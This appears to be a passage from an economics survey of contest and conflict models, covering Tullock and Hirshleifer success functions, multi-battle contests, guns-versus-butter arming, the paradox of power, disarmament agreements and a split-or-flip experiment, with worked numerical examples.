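A minimum bid differs from an entry fee because it counts towards winning. Hillman and Samet consider an all-pay auction in which nobody receives the prize unless someone bids at least the minimum. With a prize of 100 and a minimum of 50, two rivals spend 75 in total on average, and a quarter of contests end with no bids and no winner. As the number of rivals grows, average total spending falls towards 50, because each rival becomes more reluctant to risk a large outlay. Hillman and Samet still call this complete dissipation, since expected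 spending equals the expected value of the prize actually awarded.

All these calculations assume that rivals care only about the average return. Hillman and Samet show that rivals who dislike risk spend less than the prize on average, however many of them compete. Suppose each of two rivals would accept a guaranteed 38 in place of an even chance of 100, regardless of how much they already have. Their average combined spending on a prize of 100 falls from 100 to about 84. With very many such rivals, it falls to about 78, so opening the contest to more people reduces the waste under these conditions.

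### Can rivals agree to spend nothing?

As the example of 25 and 25 showed, zero effort by everyone cannot be an equilibrium in Tullock's contest. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traces this result to the assumption that only the ratio of efforts matters, which means that spending one dollar against an opponent who spends nothing wins the prize as surely as spending a million.

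Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the efforts. The first rival's chance is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

where k measures how much a given lead improves the odds. Economists call this the difference form, or the logit form, and Tullock's formula the ratio form. In the difference form, a rival who spends nothing still has some chance of winning or keeps some share of the prize.

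If both rivals spend nothing, each has an even chance of winning. One unit of effort would raise a rival's chance by about k/4, which is worth kV/4. If that is at most the unit's cost of 1, the rival has no reason to spend it. Further units are worth even less, because extra effort has the most effect when the two sides are level. Zero effort by both is therefore an equilibrium when V is at most 4/k.

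In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is 100 and k is 0.04, which is exactly at this limit. Spending 10 more than the other rival would raise a rival's chance of winning from 50 to 59.9 percent, which is worth 9.9 but costs 10. Both rivals therefore do better to spend nothing, and each expects 50 instead of the 25 it would expect in Tullock's contest with m = 1.

Cheaper effort does not change spending in the ratio form, but in the difference form it can start a contest where there was none. If the price of effort falls by half in this example, the first unit still brings a gain worth about 1 but costs only 0.5, so the peace breaks down.

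The difference form also allows one side to submit, spending nothing. Hirshleifer keeps k at 0.04 and makes the prize worth 400 to one rival and 100 to the other. The first spends 65.8 and the second nothing. The first gets 93.3 percent of the prize, for a net gain of 307.4, and the second gets the remaining 6.7 percent, which it values at 6.7. If the second matched the first's effort, it would get half the prize, worth 50 to it, at a cost of 65.8. This outcome is impossible in the ratio form, because a rival facing no opposition would keep cutting its own effort until the other found it worthwhile to spend something.

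Hirshleifer argues that the ratio form suits battles on open ground, where both sides are well informed and the stronger one can press its advantage. The difference form suits conflicts in which the loser can take refuge or the victor tires before collecting everything. He cites the occurrence of peace and surrender as evidence against relying on the ratio form alone. But peace may have other causes, such as fear of later retaliation, so it cannot show which formula is right.

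The difference form has its own weakness because it gives a lead of 10 the same effect whether the rivals spend 10 and 0 or 1,010 and 1,000. A campaign probably gains less from outspending its opponent by a fixed amount when both have already spent a fortune. Corchón objects that the form's probabilities also change with the unit of measurement, for example from dollars to cents. Adjusting k to the new unit solves only this second problem.

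### What the ratio form assumes

Skaperdas (1996) worked out which assumptions lead to each formula. Corchón lists five basic ones:

- Any rival who makes some effort has some chance of winning.
- A rival's chance rises with its own effort and falls with the effort of others.
- Only effort matters, so two rivals who exchange efforts also exchange chances.
- When only some of the rivals take part, the effort of those who stay out has no effect on the result.
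- When some rivals drop out, the chances of those who remain keep the same proportions to each other.

Together these assumptions imply that each rival's chance of winning is some function of its own effort, divided by the sum of that function over all the rivals. If multiplying every effort by the same number must also leave the chances unchanged, the function is xᵐ, which gives the ratio form. If instead adding the same amount to every effort must leave them unchanged, the result is the difference form.

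The last assumption on the list is the most doubtful. If three rivals have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent and the third drops out, the assumption requires the other two to have 62.5 and 37.5 percent. Corchón gives a counterexample from a sports league in which every team plays every other. Team 1 always takes more points than Team 2 from their matches against each other, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. But half the time Team 3 beats Team 1 in both their matches, and Team 2 then wins the league on points. Teams 1 and 2 therefore each win the league half the time, but Team 1 would always win if Team 3 were not in the league.

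The problem arises whenever a third party affects one rival more than another, as a minor candidate can in an election. The assumption matters much less with only two rivals, because if one drops out, no contest remains. Predictions are therefore more reliable for two rivals than for ten.

*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews several other derivations, which start from the way a contest works. In one, a rival's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and the best performance wins. If luck follows a particular probability distribution, this gives the ratio form, and a higher m means luck matters less. In another, due to Baye and Hoppe, firms run research trials and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If every trial is equally promising, a firm that runs 10 of the 40 trials has the best idea one time in four, as the formula predicts with m = 1. The assumption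 of a fixed prize fits less well, because more trials also tend to produce a more valuable idea.

These derivations show that the ratio form is reasonable in some settings, but they don't give the value of m in any actual contest. Jia and colleagues explain why m is hard to estimate. Researchers rarely observe effort directly, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers in wars, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics that also affect who wins. The resulting errors in measuring effort distort the estimate of how strongly it affects the outcome.

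Results can also influence effort. In a study of professional basketball, Jia removed games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. He also removed games late in the season, when some teams already knew where they would finish. Otherwise, the data would partly have shown the effect of winning on effort rather than the reverse.

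Even with good data, researchers may be unable to identify the right formula. Jia and colleagues report that the ratio form, the difference form and a close relative of the difference form are practically indistinguishable in data. One early comparison favoured the close relative over the difference form, and another found the opposite. Replacing effort with its logarithm in the difference form gives the ratio form, so a researcher who has only a rough substitute for effort may be unable to tell which scale is correct.

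This uncertainty matters because the predictions depend heavily on the formula. In Tullock's contest, predicted waste is proportional to m, so an estimate of 1 implies twice as much waste as an estimate of 0.5. The choice between the ratio and difference forms can also determine whether the model allows a peace in which no rival spends anything.

A similar problem arises in very large contests, where Cornes and Hartley show that the share of the prize dissipated depends on the effect of very small outlays. If the effect of effort follows xᵐ with m = 0.5, many rivals dissipate only half the prize. But if the marginal effect of effort at zero is finite, however large, they dissipate nearly all of it. Two success functions can therefore be almost identical over the observed range of spending and still imply waste that differs by a factor of two.

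### Contests with several battles

Many contests are decided over several rounds. US presidential candidates compete state by state for their party's nomination, and Apple and Samsung fought over patents in several countries between 2011 and 2018. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask whether rivals in such contests can together spend as much as the prize is worth, especially when the contest might continue indefinitely.

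The model has two rivals who value the prize equally and care only about the average return. They choose their effort separately for each battle, knowing who won the earlier ones. Their chances in a battle depend only on the ratio of their efforts, and extra effort brings diminishing returns, which in Tullock's formula means that m is at most 1. The contest must also be nontrivial, meaning that some finite series of results would decide it.

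Under these conditions, Deng and colleagues prove that the rivals never dissipate the whole prize. If L is the smallest number of battles that can decide the contest, total expected effort is less than

(1 − φᴸ) × V

Here φ is the fraction of the stake that each of two evenly matched rivals keeps, on average, after paying for its effort in a single battle. With m = 1, φ is one quarter, because each rival expects a net gain of 25 from a prize of 100. The upper limit on spending is therefore 75 for a single battle and 93.75 for a best-of-three contest, and actual spending is well below both.

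The best-of-three contest, with a prize of 100 and m = 1, shows why. If each rival has won once, the third battle is an ordinary contest for 100. The rivals spend 50 between them and each expects a net gain of 25.

The second battle is less even. The leader gets 100 if it wins and enters the third battle expecting 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The trailing rival expects 25 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so it has only 25 at stake. The leader spends 14.1, the trailing rival spends 4.7, and the leader wins three times in four.

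In the discouragement effect, an early loss lowers the value of winning the next battle, because the loser would still face another one. The loser therefore spends less, so the leader can spend less too. The rivals spend 32.8 on the first battle and 18.8 on the second. The third takes place only a quarter of the time, so it adds 12.5 on average. Total expected spending is about 64.

That is more than the 50 they would have spent on a single battle, so dividing a contest into stages can increase waste. The discouragement effect limits this waste. In a tug-of-war, where a rival must get a certain number of wins ahead, the contest can last forever, yet with a required lead of two, total expected spending is only about 63. Deng and colleagues show that, however large the required lead, spending stays below a fixed fraction (less than 1) of the prize.

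They attribute this to exchangeability, meaning that only the number of wins matters, not their order. An early win then counts for the rest of the contest, and the rival who is behind eventually almost gives up. If the winner must instead win several battles in a row, a single loss wipes out the leader's progress. When two wins in a row are required, total expected spending is about 68. As the required number grows, spending approaches the full prize.

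Spending also approaches the full prize in a tug-of-war with a large required lead if the score has some chance of returning to zero after every battle. In general, Deng and colleagues find that this happens exactly when leads are temporary, meaning that one rival at some point comes close to defeat and the contest then very probably reverses, bringing the other just as close.

The theorem rules out only full dissipation, and under some rules the rivals can come so close to it that the difference has no practical importance. The theorem also requires diminishing returns, which excludes the cases that do reach full dissipation in a single battle, such as the all-pay auction and Tullock's contest with two rivals and m = 2. Deng and colleagues prove their results for two players and leave a full analysis of larger contests to later work.

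Deng and colleagues apply their model mainly to competition between firms when technology keeps changing. Nokia's lead in older mobile phones lost much of its value when smartphones arrived, and Kodak's lead in film lost its value with digital cameras. If firms expect such changes, those behind have a reason to keep investing, and the leader has to respond. In this model, firms can waste more of the prize when the leader keeps changing than when an early winner stays ahead. Deng and colleagues use Nokia and Kodak as illustrations and do not measure what either firm or its rivals spent.

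## How much is wasted when rivals must also produce?

When rivals fight over a harvest they grow themselves, the people guarding or raiding are not farming, so the fight shrinks the harvest. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice between producing and taking in 1954. His model had no discernible impact, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, and economists did not return to the subject until the late 1980s, led largely by Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

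In the simplest version, each of n rivals has resources R. It puts x into arms and the rest into production, which yields one unit of output per unit of resources. All output goes into a common pool, which is now the prize V, and the ratio-form contest success function determines each rival's share.

Suppose one rival raises its arms by 1 percent. As in a fixed-prize contest, its share rises by about m × p(1 − p) percentage points, which is worth m × p(1 − p) × V/100. The extra arms reduce output by x/100, but the rival would have received only the fraction p of that output, so it loses only p × x/100. It stops adding arms when the gain equals the loss, at

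x = m(1 − p)V

With a fixed prize, the corresponding effort was m × p(1 − p) × V. The factor p has disappeared because the others now bear part of the loss in output caused by each rival's arms. Two equal rivals therefore devote twice as much effort, relative to the prize, as in a fixed-prize contest.

If all the rivals are alike, then p = 1/n and V = n(R − x). Substituting these gives x = m(n − 1)(R − x), so the share of its resources that each rival puts into arms is

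x/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

With two rivals, m = 1 and R = 100, each spends 50 on arms. Together they produce 100 instead of the 200 they could produce without arms, and each ends up with 50. Neither can gain by changing its own spending alone. A rival that raised its arms to 60 would get 54.5 percent of a pool of 90, or 49.1, and one that cut them to 40 would get 48.9.

| Number of rivals | Arms share at m = 0.5 | Arms share at m = 1 | Arms share at m = 2 |
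|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |

When m = 1, total output equals R for any number of rivals. Five or ten rivals with 100 each produce 100 in total, the same as one could have produced alone. Each additional rival brings another 100 in resources but adds nothing to what the group consumes.

Those five rivals spend 400 on arms to divide a pool of 100, a dissipation ratio of 4. In a fixed-prize contest they would stay out rather than spend so much, but here no rival can stay out, because one that put everything into production would lose its output to those who had armed. For the same reason, the model has an equilibrium at levels of decisiveness where Tullock's contest has none. With two rivals and m = 3, for example, each puts three quarters of its resources into arms.

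The figures for large groups depend heavily on the assumption of a common pool, in which every rival can seize the output of every other. If ten rivals were split into five pairs and each could seize only its partner's output, the arms share at m = 1 would fall from 90 percent to 50.

### Growth and the wasted fraction

The share of resources spent on arms does not depend on the level of resources, R. If two rivals' resources each grow from 100 to 200, each spends 100 on arms instead of 50, and total waste doubles from 100 to 200. The wasted fraction remains one half, but the rivals still gain from growth, since each ends up with 100 instead of 50.

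The rivals still put half their resources into arms whether growth comes from better production or better weapons, as long as both share in it equally. If a unit of resources yields twice as much output, the pool is worth twice as much, but the rivals also give up twice as much output for each unit of arms. If a unit of resources produces twice as many weapons, both arsenals double and each rival's share of the pool stays the same.

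This scale invariance requires several assumptions. The rivals' chances of winning must depend only on the ratio of their arms. Output and arms must both rise in proportion to the resources used to produce them, with no fixed costs and no minimum that people need to live on. The share of output that others can seize must stay constant as the rivals grow richer.

### Property that others cannot seize

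Most people can count on keeping at least some of what they produce. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, build this into the model by making a fraction s of each side's output secure. Only the rest enters the pool.

Security weakens the incentive to arm in two ways. It leaves less to win, and it makes arms more expensive, because a rival that moves resources out of production loses output it would certainly have kept. With two equal rivals and m = 1, a 1 percent rise in arms brings a gain of (1 − s)(R − x)/200. It reduces output by x/100, of which the rival would have kept s + (1 − s)/2, so it costs (1 + s)x/200. The two are equal when

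x/R = (1 − s)/2

If 80 percent of output is secure, each of two rivals puts 10 percent of its resources into arms instead of 50 percent. With R = 100, each then produces 90 and ends up with 90. With five rivals, the same security cuts the arms share from 80 percent to 16 percent. Security reduces the arms share proportionally less when contests are more decisive. With two rivals and m = 2, it cuts the share from 67 percent to 18 percent.

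Arms spending alone is not enough to work out how secure rivals are, because the formula also depends on m. An arms share of 2 percent would imply a secure share of 96 percent if m = 1 but about 92 percent if m = 0.5, and s is as hard to observe as m. Unless someone measures security separately, almost any low level of spending can be made to fit the model.

The secure share of output can vary. In *Differentials in Property Rights in a two sector-economy*, Caruso (2012) has two rivals choose between arms, contested production and production that nobody can seize. He has in mind countries where armed groups fight over mines or oil while small factories and farms operate in relative safety. The safe sector has diminishing returns, so each additional unit of resources adds less output than the one before.

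Suppose a rival that puts y units into the safe sector produces 6√y there. It keeps all of this output but only half of what it adds to the contested pool, so it moves resources into the safe sector until another unit there yields only half a unit of output. That happens at y = 36, whatever its total resources R. With R = 100, the rival splits the remaining 64 equally between arms and contested production, so arms take 32 percent of its resources. With R = 200, 164 remain, and the arms share rises to 41 percent. Growth now increases the wasted fraction, because the safe sector still takes only 36 units.

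The waste in this case is also larger than the resources put into arms. Without any threat, each rival with R = 100 would put only 9 units into the safe sector and have a total income of 109. Under threat, its income is 68. Of the 41 it loses, 32 go into arms. It loses the other 9 because it moves more resources into the safe sector, where they produce less.

Waste can occur even with no arms at all, so counting only weapons can miss it. Caruso describes a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas in which rivals can make an inferior substitute for butter, called margarine, that is safe from seizure. If the substitute is productive enough relative to how decisive conflict is, they may make nothing else. For example, if a unit of resources yields 0.6 units of margarine, two rivals with 100 units of resources each would have 60 units of margarine apiece. That is better than the 50 that guns and butter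 would leave them, but 40 percent less than they could produce if property were secure.

Caruso draws a policy lesson from Ross's comparison of Indonesia and Nigeria. Indonesian governments supported farming and manufacturing, while Nigerian governments concentrated on oil, and conflict persisted in the Niger Delta. The contrast fits the model, but it is weak evidence because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

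### The paradox of power

Suppose one rival starts with 120 and the other with 80, with all output insecure and m = 1. In the model, each side spends 50 on arms, so the richer one produces 70 and the poorer one 30. They divide the total of 100 equally, so each ends up with 50 even though the richer one started with 50 percent more.

Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because a unit of arms raises each side's share by the same amount and reduces each side's output by the same amount, so both stop at the same level of arms. That level is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. The poorer side has little output of its own to protect and a lot of its opponent's to take.

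The result holds as long as the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's arms. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, shows that this is possible up to a resource ratio of 3 to 1. At that limit, with resources of 150 and 50, the poorer side puts everything it has into arms. With a larger gap, Hirshleifer's strong form of the paradox, in which incomes are equal, gives way to a weak form, in which incomes are merely less unequal than resources. At 180 against 20, the poorer side spends all 20 on arms and the richer side spends 43. The poorer side ends up with about 43 and the richer side with about 94, a little over twice as much, although it started with nine times as much.

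In this last case the poorer side has more than doubled what it started with, so it would lose if property became secure. Partial security can hurt it too. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that a side with less than a quarter of total resources loses as the secure share of output rises. When resources are split 160 to 40, the poorer side gets 48 if 20 percent of output is secure but only 42 if 80 percent is. The poorer side may therefore oppose a reform that reduces total waste. But when the split is 120 to 80, both sides gain from better security.

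Hirshleifer's examples include the Vietnam War and the poor nomadic tribes that preyed on richer cities. These cases show that poorer sides sometimes do well against richer ones, but not that the model correctly explains why. In Vietnam, the weaker side may have fought harder because it cared more about the outcome, which a fixed-prize contest model would also predict.

The richer side can end up with more even when its opponent matches its arms. If 80 percent of output is secure, rivals with resources of 120 and 80 still put 10 each into arms, but they finish with 106 and 74 because each keeps most of its own output.

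Destruction also favours the richer side. In the version of the model that Garfinkel and Syropoulos use for war, the winner takes everything insecure, but the loser's output suffers extra damage as it is seized. Each side then values its own output more than its rival's, so the side with more output has more reason to arm. If nothing is secure and half the loser's output is lost this way, the richer side arms with 45 and the poorer side with 41. The richer side wins 53 percent of the time, and the two sides can expect to end up with about 50 and 37 respectively.

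Some of what a victor loses may go to other people rather than be destroyed. Caruso recounts how an English squadron captured a Portuguese ship in 1592. Its cargo was worth an estimated half a million pounds, but pilfering had reduced that to £140,000 by the time Sir Walter Raleigh took charge. The commanders would count the difference as destruction, but most of it was not lost to society because it went to sailors and to thieves on the quayside.

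The paradox also depends on how the two sides' contributions combine. In the basic model, they add up. But if one side has the ore and the other the furnaces, neither can produce much without the other, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the paradox need not hold. Suppose output is twice the square root of the product of the two contributions. Rivals with resources of 120 and 80 then put about 56 and 43 into arms, and the richer side gets 57 percent of the output. The poorer side's contribution is scarcer, so each unit it diverts to arms reduces output more than a unit diverted by the richer side.

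### Better producers, weaker fighters

Higher productivity affects power differently from greater wealth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a side that is better at producing but no better at fighting arms less than its opponent and gets a smaller share, because it gives up more output for each unit of arms.

Suppose each side has 100 units of resources and m = 1, but the first produces four units of output per unit of resources and the second only one. The first puts 42 into arms and the second 83. Total output is 250, of which the first side gets 83 and the second 167, although the first produced 233 of it. If both sides had produced one unit of output per unit of resources, each would have ended up with 50. The first side's better method therefore adds 150 to output, and 117 of that goes to its opponent. A rival that foresaw this would have little reason to invest in better methods, especially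 if they were expensive.

The result changes if the same advance also improves weapons. If the first side became four times as good at both, it would be like a rival with 400 facing one with 100. The first would get 153 and the second 124. Whether invention strengthens or weakens the inventor therefore depends on how readily others can turn it to military use, which the model takes as given.

### How anarchy ends

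So far, rivals have kept control of their resources and fought only over output. In Hirshleifer (1995), *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, they also fight over the resources. Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a spontaneous order, not chaos, because each contestant balances using what it already holds against fighting for more. This order is fragile, since it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough for returns to fighting to diminish strongly, and if incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

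Decisiveness matters more when resources are at stake, as a simple example shows. Two rivals hold 60 and 40 units of land. Each spends the same fraction of its land's yield on arms, which determine how the land is divided in the next round. With decisiveness m = 0.5, the division goes from 60–40 to 55–45 and then to about 52–48, so the weaker side recovers. With m = 2, it goes to 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4. The stronger side uses the yield from its added land to arm further and win still more land, so a small initial lead becomes near-total control. The dividing line in this example is m = 1, where the division stays at 60–40. The weaker side could slow its decline by spending a larger fraction on arms, as the paradox of power suggests it would, but its yield shrinks as it loses land.

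Rivals' incomes can fall below the minimum even when decisiveness is low. In the basic model with m = 0.5 and 200 units of land shared equally, two rivals get 67 each after arming, four get 20, and five get 13. If each needs 15 to survive, the land supports only four, although it could support thirteen if nobody armed. Growth helps here even though it doesn't change the fraction wasted, because doubling the land would give five rivals 27 each.

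Hirshleifer expects that when anarchy fails, it will give way either to a formless condition he calls amorphy or to a more organised system such as hierarchy. A rival that holds 96 percent of the land is already close to being a ruler. But hierarchy need not end the waste, because Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that traditional hierarchies tend to reduce conflict among their subjects while moving it to a higher and better organised level, between rulers.

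Rulers also need arms against their own subjects. Caruso's survey describes a 1991 model by Grossman in which a ruler taxes peasant families, who divide their time between farming, soldiering and rebellion. Heavier taxes discourage farming and make a successful rebellion more likely. Even if nobody rebels, the possibility leads the ruler to hire soldiers and keep taxes down. Society loses the farm work those soldiers could have done, but the peasants pay lower taxes than they would without the threat of rebellion.

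### Peace without property rights

With the ratio form, rivals who produce for a common pool always arm, just as rivals for a fixed prize always spend something. *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) finds that rivals can avoid conflict even if they meet only once and nobody enforces their claims. Caruso's survey describes three possible outcomes of the model, in which neither side, one side or both sides arm. Both sides can stay unarmed only with a success function, such as the difference form, in which an unarmed side still keeps a share.

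Here too, k measures how much a lead improves the odds. If two equal rivals are unarmed, a first unit of arms raises one side's share of the pool by about k/4. The pool is 2R, so this gain is worth about kR/2. Making the unit reduces the pool by one unit of output, but the side that arms loses only half of that, because its rival would have received the other half. Neither side therefore arms if kR is at most 1. With R = 100, this means k can be no more than 0.01. If the two sides competed for a fixed prize of 200 instead, they would stay unarmed up to k = 0.02, because each would lose the full unit it spent on arms.

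Scale invariance does not survive this change of formula. Once kR exceeds 1, the arms share is

x/R = 1 − 1/(kR)

With k still at 0.01, rivals with 100 each spend nothing on arms, those with 200 spend half their resources, and those with 400 spend three quarters. In every case each rival ends up with 100, so all growth beyond the first 100 goes into arms. The claim that growth leaves the wasted fraction unchanged therefore depends on the ratio form. Jia and colleagues found the two forms practically indistinguishable in data.

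Peace also requires the two sides to be similarly productive. Suppose k = 0.01 and R = 100, so that equal rivals are only just at peace, with 100 each. Now suppose the first side's productivity doubles. The second side has more to take, and still gives up only one unit of output for each unit of arms. It produces 44 units of arms, while the first side stays unarmed because it would give up two units of output for each unit of arms. Total output is 256, of which the second side gets 156 and the first gets 100, the same as before its productivity doubled.

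In this outcome, only one side arms. Skaperdas describes cooperation of this kind as consistent with one side dominating the other. The unarmed side submits without any agreement, because it would lose more by resisting than it would save. The division may be unfair even though less is wasted.

Better weapons can also end a peace. If k rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in the example with two equal rivals, each goes from putting nothing into arms to putting in half its resources. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses military conflicts in which success depends on the difference in resources deployed. It identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

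### Separating attack from defence

In these models, each rival uses the same arms to protect its own output and to take the other's, whereas a wall or a minefield can only protect. In 1995, Grossman and Kim treated defence and attack as separate activities alongside production. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe Grossman and Kim's central concern as how one side can build enough defences to deter the other from arming to take its output.

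A stripped-down version has one owner, with property worth 100, and one potential attacker. The owner first spends h on defence. The attacker sees this and then chooses how much to spend on attack, z. The owner keeps the fraction

h / (h + θz)

where θ represents the offence-defence balance. If θ = 0.25, a unit of attack has a quarter of the effect of a unit of defence, and an owner who spends as much as the attacker keeps 80 percent.

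If the owner spends h on defence, the attacker's first unit of spending gains 100θ/h, so attack does not pay when h is at least 100θ. With θ = 0.25, the owner can prevent any attack by spending 25. It keeps all its property and nets 75, and the 25 is the only waste. With θ = 0.5, the owner must spend 50 to deter attack. If θ is any higher, the owner does better to accept some losses. At θ = 1, owner and attacker each spend 25 and each get half the property, as in Tullock's contest.

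As attack becomes easier, waste rises to a peak of about 56 when θ is two thirds, then falls to 31 when θ = 2 because the owner gives up most of its defence. The attacker then takes three quarters of the property while spending little. Low spending can therefore mean either that property is secure or that its owner has almost stopped defending it.

Deterrence in this model also requires the owner to build its defences first and the attacker to see them. If both sides chose at the same time with θ = 0.25, each would spend 16. The owner would lose 20 percent of its property and end up with 64 instead of 75. Spending more on defence would not help, because the attacker could not see the extra spending and would have no reason to hold back.

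## Why do rivals keep arming when they could settle?

When m = 1 and all output is open to seizure, two equal rivals with 100 each spend 50 apiece on arms and produce 100 between them. They still have to decide whether to fight. If fighting would destroy 30 of the 100, the winner would take the remaining 70, so each can expect 35 from a war. If they split the output peacefully, each gets 50. Baliga and Sjostrom quote Brito and Intriligator's 1985 remark that both sides in a war would usually have done better if the expected loser had paid the expected winner.

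The settlement saves the 30 that fighting would destroy, but it does not recover the 100 spent on arms. Neither rival can safely arm less the next time. If one came to the negotiations with 10 in arms against the other's 50, it would win a war only one time in six, and the other would have little reason to offer it more than a sixth of the pool. The pool would rise to 140, but the weaker side's share would be about 23 instead of 50.

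In an armed peace, rivals do not fight but keep paying for the arms that shape their settlement. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, compare this to a cold war. In their model, the two sides arm exactly as much when they expect to settle as when they expect to fight, because what a side could win by fighting determines the least it will accept in a settlement.

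How much rivals spend on arms in peacetime also depends on the rule for dividing the pool. The example above assumes that each side's share equals its chance of winning a war. If each side instead receives what it would expect from war, plus half of whatever peace saves, arms affect the division of only the 70 percent of the pool that would survive a war. Each side then spends 41 on arms instead of 50, and ends up with 59. If war would destroy half the pool, each spends 33 and ends up with 67. Skaperdas (2006) points out that in ordinary bargaining theory the amount to be divided is fixed, so a rule that helps one side must hurt the other. Here, arming reduces the amount to be divided, so a rule that discourages it can benefit both sides.

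Even under the better rule, the rivals spend a third or more of their resources on arms. To save those resources, they would have to agree to limit the arms themselves. McBride and Skaperdas list three common explanations for war between calculating rivals: the prize cannot be divided, one side misjudges the other's strength, or nobody can enforce a promise. The third also explains why rivals stay armed in peacetime, because a promise to disarm needs an enforcer too.

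### When can rivals trust each other to disarm?

Rivals who meet repeatedly may themselves be able to enforce a promise to disarm. If both disarm, each keeps its full 100 in every period, but if both arm, each gets 50. A rival that secretly makes a few weapons while the other has none takes the whole pool of almost 200, so each would arm if they met only once.

Now suppose each rival stays disarmed as long as the other does, and arms in every later period if the other ever cheats. The threat is credible in one respect, since neither gains by disarming alone once both have armed. A rival that weights the next period by the discount factor d compares two streams of income. Restraint is worth 100/(1 − d). Cheating brings 200 now and 50 in every later period, which is worth 200 + 50d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

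d ≥ 2/3

If cheating goes undetected for two periods, the cheater collects 200 twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d² ≥ 2/3, so d must be at least about 0.82. With four periods, d must be at least about 0.90. A victim that lost its whole harvest would notice at once, so the delay in this example is better understood as the time it takes to rearm. Slow detection has the same effect when cheating begins with hidden preparation, as it might between AI developers.

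How demanding these thresholds are depends on what d represents. If a period is a year and a government discounts the future only for interest, at 5 percent, d is about 0.95 and disarmament could survive a seven-year delay. But if there is also one chance in four each year that a new government will abandon the agreement, d falls to about 0.71, and even a two-year delay is too long.

Restraint is harder to sustain among more rivals. With n rivals, one that cheats can seize n × 100, while universal arming leaves each with 100/n, so the condition for restraint becomes d ≥ n/(n + 1). Five rivals need a discount factor of at least 0.83 and ten need at least 0.91, even if they detect cheating immediately.

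An agreement is easier to sustain if both rivals keep a few weapons. Suppose they agree to hold 12.5 each instead of nothing. A rival that cheats does best by raising its arms to 37.5, which gives it three quarters of a pool of 150, or 112.5. This is much less than the 200 it could take if both had disarmed, and the agreement holds if d is at least 0.4. Each rival gives up 12.5 per period for an agreement that much less patient governments could keep. This may be one reason why complete disarmament is so rare. McBride and Skaperdas can name only statelets such as Andorra and San Marino as examples, and note that very few countries spend less than 1 percent of national income on their armed forces.

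A high d makes disarmament possible but not certain. If each rival expects the other to arm in every period, arming is still the best reply, however patient both are. The threat of permanent punishment is also weakened because, once someone has cheated, both rivals would gain by forgiving and starting again. A rival that expects forgiveness has more reason to cheat.

### When the loser cannot come back

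The punishment also works only if the victim can still carry it out after being attacked. If a surprise attack permanently destroys the disarmed rival, the attacker also gets 200 in every later period, and no discount factor below 1 makes restraint worthwhile.

If a surprise attack eliminates the victim with probability q, and otherwise both sides arm from then on, restraint requires d to be at least 2/(3(1 − q)). A 20 percent chance of elimination raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83. If the chance is one third or more, no amount of patience is enough.

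Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, apply this reasoning to rivals who are already armed and could settle. Both would do better today by sharing the pool. But a rival that gets ahead of its opponent today will also be ahead tomorrow, so the rewards of victory compound, and a rival that settles gives up its chance at them. War can therefore break out even when both sides fully understand each other.

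McBride and Skaperdas reduce the argument to a simple comparison. Two rivals compete for a prize of V = 100 in every period, and each must spend 30 per period on arms as long as both survive. A war destroys 30 of the prize once. It eliminates the loser, so the winner then enjoys the full 100 in every later period with no need for arms. Between them, the rivals lose 30 by fighting and save 60 in each later period. The saving is worth 60d/(1 − d), which exceeds 30 when d is above one third. In general, if a war destroys D and each side spends x on arms per period, the rivals fight when

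d > D/(D + 2x)

Payments between the rivals cannot prevent this war. When d is 0.5, each expects 55 from fighting and 40 from an equal settlement. Settlement is worth only 80 to the two of them together, so any division leaves at least one with less than 55. In other models, such as one Fearon published in 1995, a declining power attacks because its rising rival cannot commit to future restraint and cannot concede enough now to make up for what it could demand later. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the two sides are identical, so neither is declining, and they would fight even if there were no limit on what one could pay the other.

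The calculation holds arms fixed at 30, but patience also raises arms, because the rivals are competing partly for the winner's future income. With m = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula in the paper's appendix implies that each side would spend 30 when d is one third, 42.5 when d is one half, and 55 when d is 0.6. In the last case, the two sides together would spend 110 in every period of peace for a prize of 100.

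The two effects of the future come from different assumptions about defeat. Patience supports restraint when a loser can recover and retaliate, but it makes victory more valuable when defeat is permanent. McBride and Skaperdas argue that many wars fit the second case. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough that both sides should have learned each other's strength. The First World War continued long after the stalemate in the trenches had made it clear that nobody would win quickly. These cases weaken explanations based on ignorance, but they do not show that the prospect of permanent dominance kept the fighting going, since rivals who could not trust any peace offer would also have fought on.

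### An experiment with splitting and fighting

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. To keep the wording neutral, the instructions called peace "split" and war "flip". In each match, two students competed for 100 points per round, and each paid a fee of 30. If both chose to split, each received 50, for a net 20, in that round and every later one. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. Flipping destroyed 30 points, so the winner got a net 40 in the first round, then 100 in each later round. The loser lost the 30-point fee in the first round and got nothing afterwards.

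After each round, the match continued with a known probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which corresponds to d. Theory predicts flipping when this probability is above one third.

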